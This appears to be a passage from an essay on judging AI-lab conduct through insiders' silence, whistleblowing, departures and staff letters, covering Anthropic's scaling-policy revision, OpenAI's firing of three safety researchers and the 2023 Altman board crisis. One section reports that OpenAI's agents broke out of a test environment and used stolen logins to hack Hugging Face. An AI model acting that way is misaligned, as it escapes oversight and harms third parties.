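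This testimony is valuable because Karnofsky noticed the bias in his own working conditions and described it publicly. But people under that kind of pressure aren't well placed to judge whether they gave in to it. He also has a personal stake in the company because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, as a commenter pointed out in the 2023 thread *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. A critic called aysja drew the opposite lesson from his account, arguing that if the prospect of a pause distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk, the company's ability to govern itself was in doubt, yet it had responded by committing itself to less.

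Other staff defended the change with varying degrees of regret. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects many of their statements. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that it was a U-turn. Sam Bowman, a researcher, said Anthropic had misjudged what the political environment would be by now. Drake Thomas, who had argued a few months earlier that Anthropic's staff would make a deception hard to sustain, felt "something like mourning or grief" for the original policy but thought the new one was better.

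Thomas also admitted that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic and many of its employees had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed "pretty poor judgement" and counted himself among those who had acted poorly.

The critics complained mainly about those earlier assurances. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. When another critic said the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. After the change, Hubinger said he had only been describing the policy's conditions, not promising that Anthropic would never change them.

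### A justified change or a broken promise

A company can be right to abandon a promise and still have broken it. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he called unworkable, but he also thought the company should be held accountable for having made the promise.

It matters whether the promise allowed for the change. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy. The previous version also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Mowshowitz objects that version 3.0 goes well beyond this, because Anthropic is now willing to cross such a threshold first.

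A change is also easier to justify if the company has learned something it couldn't have known before. Anthropic had to run its tests to find out how ambiguous they would be. But Karnofsky acknowledged that the poor prospects for regulation weren't new, and Habryka says he had long told Anthropic's staff that they couldn't achieve security against state hackers. He says almost all of them dismissed this.

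People may also have relied on the promise. Thomas accepted that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety, though he thought the impression that Anthropic wouldn't advance the state of the art had mattered more. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic was responsible for letting people think it had bound itself. If its leaders knew how widespread this belief was and let it stand, the case would be closer to deceit, but the public record doesn't settle whether they did.

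Anthropic announced the change openly instead of waiting for a model to trigger a pause and then quietly carrying on, which counts in its favour. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises, thanked it for that. The February decision was therefore not misconduct as defined earlier. There is more serious doubt about what Anthropic let people believe before then.

Thomas wrote that early discussion of something like the new policy was widely accessible to staff by January 2025, more than a year before the announcement. Many employees could therefore have known that the company was considering dropping a commitment that outsiders still relied on. Judging by what Thomas and Bowman said later, at least some of them saw this as sensible work on a flawed policy. They may have been right, but anyone who took the staff's calm as a sign that the commitment was secure would have been wrong.

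Staff didn't always agree on what the policy required, either. Karnofsky recalled that some colleagues thought one of its security standards required the company to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model. Others thought the standard was much lower. Employees who disagree about what a standard requires will disagree about whether the company has broken it.

### Why insiders may still be right

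Some labs do recruit people who, unlike the complacent recruits in the essay's toy case, are unusually alert to these dangers. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, the head of METR named, off the top of her head, 30 people at Anthropic who she believed had worked on AI safety for years before joining. If Anthropic's leaders hid evidence that a model was dangerous, these people should be much more likely than typical engineers to see why it mattered.

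Anthropic's staff chose to join a company that builds the technology they fear, and many people who reject the reasoning behind that choice would never have applied. The staff may therefore be very good at recognising a dangerous model but less good at recognising when the argument that worse rivals would otherwise lead has become an excuse.

Employees can protect themselves by deciding in advance what would make them leave. One person who joined Anthropic in 2021 has described writing down such conditions, some before starting the job and others as new issues arose. They include a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board without a good replacement. Some of the conditions are absolute and others leave room for judgement, but the employee has decided not to count pay or pledged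 donations as a reason to stay.

A written line is a good defence against gradual change, because the employee can compare the company's conduct with an old standard instead of with its conduct last month. It works less well if the company can rewrite the standard. After version 3.0 came out, another commenter asked this employee why the change didn't count as a violation, and what would. Outsiders also can't check most of the employee's conditions, because the employee has published only a sample of them.

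Insiders may also be calm because they know more. People outside Anthropic could read the old policy but couldn't see how it was distorting the company's risk assessments. Selection shapes the critics' opinions as well as the insiders', because people who think that building frontier AI is indefensible tend to stay out of the labs. Selection can't by itself show which side is right.

Predictions are a better test. Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would eventually force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market's estimate was about 0%. Habryka was also closer to the truth about security against state hackers. But Anthropic did put its stricter safeguards against biological weapons into use in May 2025, and Karnofsky believes it wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the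 policy. These are only a few cases, and critics naturally remember the ones they got right. Employees who think outsiders misunderstand their company could publish more such predictions, with dates, before the next policy change.

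## What speaking up or leaving costs, and what it tells outsiders

When speaking up could end an employee's career, outsiders can infer little from her silence, because she may have recognised misconduct and decided to say nothing. If she does speak up or leave, they have to work out what she is objecting to, which departing employees often don't make clear.

### What whistleblowers in other industries paid

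Employees who expose large frauds usually suffer for it. In Dyck and colleagues' study of large US companies, 45% of the employee whistleblowers didn't identify themselves. Of those who did, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their duties. Many said they wouldn't do it again. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and their employers would presumably dispute some of them.

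A few whistleblowers became rich. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and the successful claimants in the study collected $46.7 million on average. Such rewards are more common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, against 14% in other industries, and the difference remained after the economists controlled for other features of each industry. They found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, though they had only about two years of later cases to study.

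Even large rewards don't make employees' silence very informative. Suppose health care otherwise resembles the whole sample, so that companies reveal about 30% of known frauds themselves and only a third of all frauds come to light. Employees would then expose roughly 10% of all health-care frauds, compared with 3% elsewhere. If an outsider thought there was a 10% chance of fraud at a health-care company, learning that no employee had exposed any would lower that estimate only to about 9%.

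Lab employees can claim rewards for reporting only some kinds of misconduct. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips, so an employee who proved that a lab had lied to investors might receive a large award. But an employee would probably get nothing for revealing that the lab had secretly skipped a test of whether its model could help make biological weapons, unless the lab had also deceived investors or a government customer about it.

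Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at a wider range of wrongdoing, including safety violations. They drew 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of these people suffered retaliation, a range that reflects unclear evidence in some cases. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of the whistleblowers, and at least four people received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of about half, though it helped those of at least 17%.

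Fear of retaliation was only one thing that discouraged them. At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they reported, and at least 47% stood to lose socially. Social losses could be especially large in AI, which Beri and Baker describe as a relatively tight-knit industry. A researcher who accuses her chief executive may have friends, and perhaps a housemate, who work at the same company.

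Half of the whistleblowers first reported to somebody inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. Outsiders may therefore see nothing during the months when an employee is complaining to her managers, even if she later goes public.

Neither study includes people who discovered wrongdoing and said nothing. Beri and Baker's sample also leaves out reports that failed, and it favours famous cases. These gaps could bias the retaliation figures in either direction. People who expected the worst retaliation may have kept quiet, which would make speaking up look safer than it is for a typical employee. But a dramatic dismissal helps make a whistleblower famous, which would make speaking up look more dangerous.

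The missing people matter even more for interpreting motives. At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers had moral motives, but that doesn't show that principled employees can be relied on to speak up. Suppose 100 employees learn of some misconduct, and 80 of them are highly principled. If eight of the principled employees and one of the others speak up, 89% of the whistleblowers are principled, even though 90% of the principled employees kept quiet. Drake Thomas may be right that Anthropic is full of people who would quit over a deception. Testing this would require knowing how many such people kept quiet in comparable cases, and neither study provides that number.

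### What lab employees asked for

In June 2024, weeks after the public learned of OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An engineer who believes her lab is quite legally building something catastrophic has no crime to report. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

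1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that people had already earned.
2. They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the concern had failed.

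The fourth would be the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would have to judge for themselves whether the other methods had failed. A company with honest leaders might reasonably fear that an employee would misjudge this and publish something dangerous. But without it, leaders who ignore every internal complaint can lawfully fire the person who then goes to a newspaper.

The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators, partly by making employees give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

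Later in 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which gives staff an anonymous reporting line and forbids retaliation. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy, and that complaints about the officer in charge of it could go to the board. It also said that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Anthropic has since published a whistleblowing policy too.

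These policies mostly address the second demand, and only part of it. An anonymous line also offers little protection in a small team. If three people saw a test result and one of them complains about it, an executive looking for the source has only three suspects.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has campaigned for every lab to publish its whistleblowing policy. It also helps insiders question independent experts without revealing their identity or confidential information. This could help employees who are afraid to speak up, and also those who aren't sure whether they have seen misconduct, because they can ask someone who doesn't share their employer's assumptions. The initiative also collects cases of people who have spoken up about AI companies, but like the other samples, the collection leaves out those who never did.

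### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

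The second ground is broader than it might seem, because the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A safety researcher who discovers that her lab has secretly ignored its own framework can now report a breach of the law, whereas before 2026 she might have had only a broken promise to complain about. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their officers and directors on it every quarter, except any who are accused in a complaint.

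SB 53 does not give the same protection to a salesperson or a product engineer, though an older California law protects employees in general if they report suspected illegality to the government. SB 53 also does not cover leaks to journalists or outside safety groups. It offers whistleblowers no reward, and its fines, at most $1 million per violation, are small for frontier labs. Even if whistleblowers received 30% of a fine, they would get at most $300,000 per violation, which many lab researchers earn in less than a year.

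The EU AI Act relies on an older law, the Whistleblower Directive, which has covered reports of breaches of the act since August 2026. The directive protects current staff, former employees and contractors. If a company punishes someone who has made a report, the company has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive can also protect people who go public, for instance if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

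US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. It would protect staff who report a breach of federal law, a security failure that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee fired for such a report could get her job back and receive double her lost pay. The bill would not limit this protection to safety staff.

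The table gives a rough reading of how each law applies to the main kinds of misconduct a lab's leaders could commit.

| Misconduct | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a safety test | If the lab's framework required it or the danger is catastrophic | If the act required it | If this leaves a substantial and specific danger |
| Hiding an incident | If the act required the lab to report it | If the act required the lab to report it | If the danger is substantial and specific |
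| Breaking a public commitment | If it was in the published framework | If the act also required it | If this is illegal or dangerous |
| Misleading the board | Rarely | Rarely | If this breaks federal law |
| Misleading investors | No | No | Yes |
| Secret deals and lobbying | No | No | If these break federal law |
| Secretly changing a model to favour its leaders | Probably not | Possibly | If this is illegal or dangerous |

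US securities law already protects and rewards people who report lies to investors. The largest gaps are lies to the board and broken promises that no law required the company to make. What Helen Toner says Sam Altman told the board is probably an example of the first, and OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team is an example of the second. These are also the kinds of misconduct that outsiders most need insiders to reveal.

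### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. In July, the company had revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI allowed two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its internal records. Korbak and Balesni both worked on the investigation.

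On 1 September the technology publication The Information ran an article about OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

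The company reportedly found that the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). It suspected them of passing him details of its model designs and fired them on 1 October.

OpenAI said it fired the three researchers over a "breach of trust" and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said the three had broken its policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

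The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He called the firings pretextual. By Korbak's account, as Forlini reports it, OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and had put nothing in writing. Yet when OpenAI explained the firings to Fortune, it didn't link them to METR.

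In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues say they were not the source for the Astra article, and that it had harmed their efforts to persuade several companies to limit the development of models that people can't monitor. Balesni says he discussed that work with board members and senior executives, told his managers what he was doing, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The letter also mentions a rumour that the three had shared a memo meant for the board. They say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they couldn't answer it.

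Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three after an investigation, and that their work involved a lot of contact with outsiders. Wang also admits opening a sensitive email meant for an executive, though she says it was an accident. The two sides disagree about whether anyone shared confidential information, whether the company's rules clearly forbade what the three did, and why OpenAI acted when it did. OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle these disputes. The disappearing messages don't settle them either, because both people leaking secrets and careful people discussing sensitive subjects would use them. If the messages were innocent, the best proof would have been the messages themselves, which are gone.

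OpenAI could also be partly right. The three may have broken a rule that their managers had previously ignored. The company could then truthfully cite the violation even if it enforced the rule only against people it found inconvenient. To judge whether it did, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treated similar conduct by employees who had no disagreement with its leaders.

In an earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another safety researcher in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The Decoder suggested the leak might have concerned Q*, a secret project on AI reasoning, but nobody outside the company knew what the two had allegedly revealed. The two cases look like a pattern, though not necessarily one of retaliation. Safety researchers talk to outside experts more than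 most engineers do, so a rule against sharing information would catch more of them even if OpenAI enforced it fairly.

Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in mid-November the company announced an agreement to embed METR and three other outside assessors.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman in a letter dated 29 October, calling the three fired researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asking him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. According to Constantin, they also asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, why that was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

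In the same letter, the lawmakers cite a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers said OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered their previous questions on 31 August. If this is right, at least two employees recognised a serious danger and warned executives, but outsiders heard nothing from them until after the attack.

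### What the remaining staff might learn

If OpenAI's account is right, its employees should conclude that they can criticise the company safely as long as they follow the rules on sensitive information. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three shared, so staff can't easily tell where the limit is, and a cautious researcher might stop talking to outside experts altogether. If the researchers' account is right, the lesson is, as Wang put it, that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next.

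On either account, employees have more reason to keep quiet outside the company than they did in August. Suppose, using invented figures, that five people know about some misconduct, and the firings lower each one's chance of speaking publicly from 10% to 5%. If they decide independently, the chance that anyone speaks falls from 41% to 23%. An outsider who began with a 10% suspicion of misconduct and heard nothing should then lower it only to about 8%, rather than to the 6% that silence would have justified before the firings. The deterrent effect should be strongest among safety researchers, who are among the people most likely to recognise that a model is dangerous.

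New laws might not have helped the three. SB 53 probably covers people in their jobs, but it protects reports to the authorities and to colleagues with the power to act, and METR and Greenblatt are neither. Whether the law covered anything the three said internally would depend on what danger or violation they had reported.

The letter also contains evidence in OpenAI's favour. Its three writers had just lost their jobs and had reason to be bitter, yet they wrote that until that week they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They called this part of what made the company special and said they were proud of their work there. They did not accuse its leaders of hiding a dangerous model or lying to the board, though they may have known of nothing like that or been unable to reveal it without breaching confidentiality. Still, their account is better evidence about OpenAI before October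 2026 than praise from a current employee.

### How to read a departure

For many lab researchers, leaving is much easier than speaking up. Rival labs are eager to hire them, and Altman has said that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An employee who dislikes what she sees can move to a competitor, keep most of her friends and never explain why she left. Resignations are therefore more common than public accusations, but they are also harder to interpret, because people with no complaint leave for the same jobs.

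The departures that led to Anthropic's founding show that a resignation can be hard for outsiders to interpret. In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of senior staff left OpenAI, led by Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research. They disagreed with how OpenAI was being run and wanted to build AI with more emphasis on safety. Amodei has since denied a popular theory that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. An outsider in 2021 could have taken their exit for a protest, a disagreement about strategy or an ambition to run a company, and all three may have been partly true. The group made no public accusation of misconduct at the time that could have settled the question.

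The departures from OpenAI in 2024 were easier to interpret because there were so many and some people gave reasons. In May, Fortune (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, were leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Aschenbrenner had already gone. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI: Exodus* that losing Sutskever and Leike would have been bad enough by itself, but was part of a larger pattern. By August, according to Fortune, about half the company's safety staff had left in the preceding months.

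That is far more than ordinary turnover. Gao and Jia found that at companies that falsified their accounts, departures rose by only 1.3 percentage points before the public knew. But many members of a team are likely to leave whenever they lose an argument about the company's direction. Many safety researchers would have left OpenAI if its leaders had openly decided to put products ahead of safety, without deceiving anyone. So the departures are strong evidence of a serious disagreement and much weaker evidence of misconduct.

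Even people who left for the same company gave different reasons. Leike said that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic a few months later to concentrate on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He said he wasn't leaving for lack of support, and praised OpenAI's leaders for investing in alignment. Someone who counted both departures as protests would have misread Schulman's, unless he was just being polite. That is hard to rule out, because people who leave on good terms can still need references, investors and friends.

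Kokotajlo gave Fortune a broader explanation of why his colleagues had left. He said OpenAI was fairly close to building AI as capable as people across most tasks but wasn't ready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what they could publish. His account is useful because it describes something outsiders could not see. But he could only guess at his colleagues' reasons, and someone who has resigned in protest may be too quick to assume that others did the same.

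An employee may leave partly because of another company's behaviour. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and NPR reports that OpenAI's Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision. Someone who read only that a researcher had quit Anthropic might have blamed Anthropic alone.

His resignation also shows that the attention a departure gets is a poor measure of misconduct. Members of Congress called for new rules after his warning, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits him with getting three senators with very different views on AI to support the same legislation. The speaker of New York's city council then asked him to testify at a hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Lawmakers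 were right to listen to a well-informed person who thinks the industry is reckless, but he wasn't alleging secret wrongdoing by Anthropic's leaders. A specific accusation in a quiet letter to a regulator might be much better evidence of that.

Outsiders learn the most from a departure when the employee gives up something to make a claim that others can check. Kokotajlo risked his vested equity for the freedom to speak, and others could later compare his account of OpenAI's exit terms with the company's own documents. A resignation message that thanks everyone and mentions a new opportunity doesn't show whether the employee was contented or horrified.

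### Who is left afterwards

When employees leave in protest, the company loses people who were willing to object. Everyone on a hypothetical ten-person safety team would learn of any misconduct in their area. Five are outspoken and each have a 20% chance of going public, while the other five each have a 2% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is about 70%. If the five outspoken members resign over the company's direction and the company replaces them with people like the other five, that chance falls to about 18%.

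After such an exodus, silence from the new team is much weaker evidence of good conduct than silence from the old one, though an outsider may take it to mean that the company has solved its problems. Silence from the old team would have reduced an outsider's suspicion of misconduct from 10% to about 3%, but silence from the new team reduces it only to about 8%. Something similar happened at Alameda, where the people most willing to challenge Sam Bankman-Fried had left before FTX opened.

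Former employees can still speak out, and some, like Kokotajlo, can do so more freely than their old colleagues. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, because a model can be obsolete within months. A researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024 couldn't have known first-hand how it monitored its agents in 2026.

Some of the objectors who left OpenAI now work at Anthropic, which may have made Anthropic's staff a better check on their leaders. This is the most persuasive part of Thomas's argument, because these people have already shown that they will leave a company whose direction they dislike. But they left for a company they preferred, and if they became unhappy with Anthropic, they might find it harder to think of a better alternative.

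## Staff letters and loyalty as evidence about a leader

Employees who sign a letter supporting a leader do not necessarily trust that leader. An open letter can look like much better evidence than a resignation, because it can carry hundreds of names and a stated reason, while a resignation usually comes from one person and outsiders often have to guess why. In November 2023 nearly every employee of OpenAI signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Sam Altman, whom it had just fired as chief executive for a lack of candour. The signatories included the two executives who had given the board its evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty.

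### What to ask about a letter

Some staff letters back a leader, as the OpenAI letter did, while others object to one or ask a third party to act. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in April 2025 a group of former staff tried to join a court case against the company, and that one of them called Altman a "person of low integrity". Later that month, former employees wrote to California's attorney general that OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company was a "palpable threat" to its nonprofit mission (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, 2025).

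Four questions help to show what any of these letters is worth as evidence about a leader:

1. What did the signers know about the leader's conduct?
2. What did they stand to gain or lose by signing?
3. Did they decide independently?
4. Did the leader want the letter?

The last question matters because the answer determines who takes the risk. People who refuse to sign a letter are in danger if the leader wants it and may stay in power, while the signers are in danger if the leader would hate it. The letter to the attorney general shows why the first question matters too. Its signers objected to a plan that OpenAI had announced, so they needed no inside knowledge, and the letter is poor evidence about anything the company's leaders were hiding.

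### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who came from outside the industry's big companies. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, and he resigned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

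By Sunday evening the directors had replaced Murati with a second interim chief. Just before midnight Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI lab there, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

The letter began circulating on Monday. About 500 people, including several executives, had signed at first, and more than 700 had by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press obtained a copy but couldn't confirm that every signature came from an employee. Altman returned within days, with a new board. Of the four directors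 who had fired him, only D'Angelo remained.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, an essay that examines Toner's account claim by claim, reproduces the letter in full. Its signers said they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman, appointed two new independent lead directors, and all resigned. Nearly all their complaints were about the board. They said the directors were incompetent, had negotiated in bad faith, and had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations.

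The signers did not write that Altman was honest or that the board's accusation was false. They had little basis for either claim, since by their own account they hadn't seen the evidence. An employee who privately suspected that Altman had misled the directors could have agreed with every sentence of the letter.

### Why they signed

Many of the signers had a lot of money at stake. A tender offer, which would let employees sell shares for cash, was under way at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* relays a Business Insider report that salaries at OpenAI typically started at $300,000, with equity worth another $2 million over four years. If the company fell apart, the sale would be cancelled and the equity might be worth nothing. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions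 of dollars were at stake.

The signers risked little by threatening to leave. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone, and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described the head of Salesforce trying to recruit them as well. A signer would keep her job and her shares if the board gave in, and could expect a job elsewhere if it didn't.

Carrying out the threat to leave for Microsoft would have cost employees much more than signing the letter. Microsoft had only verbally offered to match their pay, and one employee doubted the offer would make up for the equity they would lose. A former employee called the threat a bluff, and a current one said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. An employee who signed as a bluff to save her shares had the same reason to sign whether or not Altman had lied to the board.

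Some employees told Business Insider they had felt pressure to sign the letter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the few who refused, also described feeling pressure. Mowshowitz reports that Aschenbrenner agreed the directors should go but objected that the letter didn't call for the new board to be independent. The signers did ask for two independent lead directors, though they also suggested whom to appoint. Mowshowitz suggests that a large share of those who didn't sign had left within six months. They may have felt unwelcome because they disagreed with the company's direction, or the company may have excluded them.

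This kind of pressure grows as more people sign. When the first few employees were deciding, most of their colleagues hadn't signed either. By Monday evening only 23 names were missing, and a returning chief executive could have read them all in under a minute.

Toner later explained the letter by saying employees had heard that the only options were Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or the destruction of the company. She said some were about to make a lot of money, some loved their teams and their work, and others were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. The essay on her interview accepts that these motives must explain part of the support for him, but says she didn't show that they explained nearly all of it. It also doubts that talk of fear means much, since a journalist could probably find five employees who are scared of the chief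 executive at almost any large company. It concludes that the staff's support is "only modest evidence that the board's decision was wrong".

Some of the employees who signed the letter had a good reason to. The directors had removed a popular leader without explaining why, then replaced his successor two days later. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, Toner, one of the directors, told them that this could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever, who was in the meeting, testified that she said this and that he had disagreed. Employees had seen for themselves how the directors handled a crisis, but they had very little evidence of how Altman had treated the directors.

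### What two of the signers had told the board

In a sworn deposition in October 2025, almost two years after Altman was fired, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman before the firing. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should fire him. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

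More testimony came in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding mission. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Toner described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, and said there had been no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

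Murati's recorded testimony was the most specific. According to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, she said Altman had at times deceived her, and she worried about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". For example, Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports that Altman told Murati OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Sutskever's memos also covered a dispute about safety approval. According to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*, Murati checked Altman's claim with the company's general counsel, who said he was "confused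 where sam got that impression".

If Murati is right, this was a deception about safety that hardly anyone could have caught. She was senior enough to ask the lawyers about the shortcut, but an engineer who heard that they had approved it would have had no reason to ask.

In April 2026, a month before the trial, the *New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken to more than a hundred people close to Altman. They reported that Altman had assured the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4. According to Gizmodo, this proved to be a misrepresentation when a director asked for the paperwork. On the WNYC Studios radio programme *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found a gradual build-up of small episodes rather than a single conclusive piece of evidence. Farrow said that most of their sources felt they couldn't rely on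 what Altman told them.

Sutskever testified that he signed the letter demanding Altman's return because he was trying to stop the company from being destroyed. On the Monday of the letter, he also wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Murati, who also signed, has given different impressions at different times. In 2024, when she still worked for Altman, she told staff that the two had "a strong and productive partnership", and her lawyer denied that she had tried to get him fired. She confirmed, however, that she had given directors feedback about him when they asked.

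She may have been truthful throughout, because people can work productively with someone who sometimes deceives them. But anyone who took her signature on the letter, or Sutskever's, as vouching for Altman's honesty was mistaken. They were the two signatories who knew what the board knew, and they had signed for other reasons.

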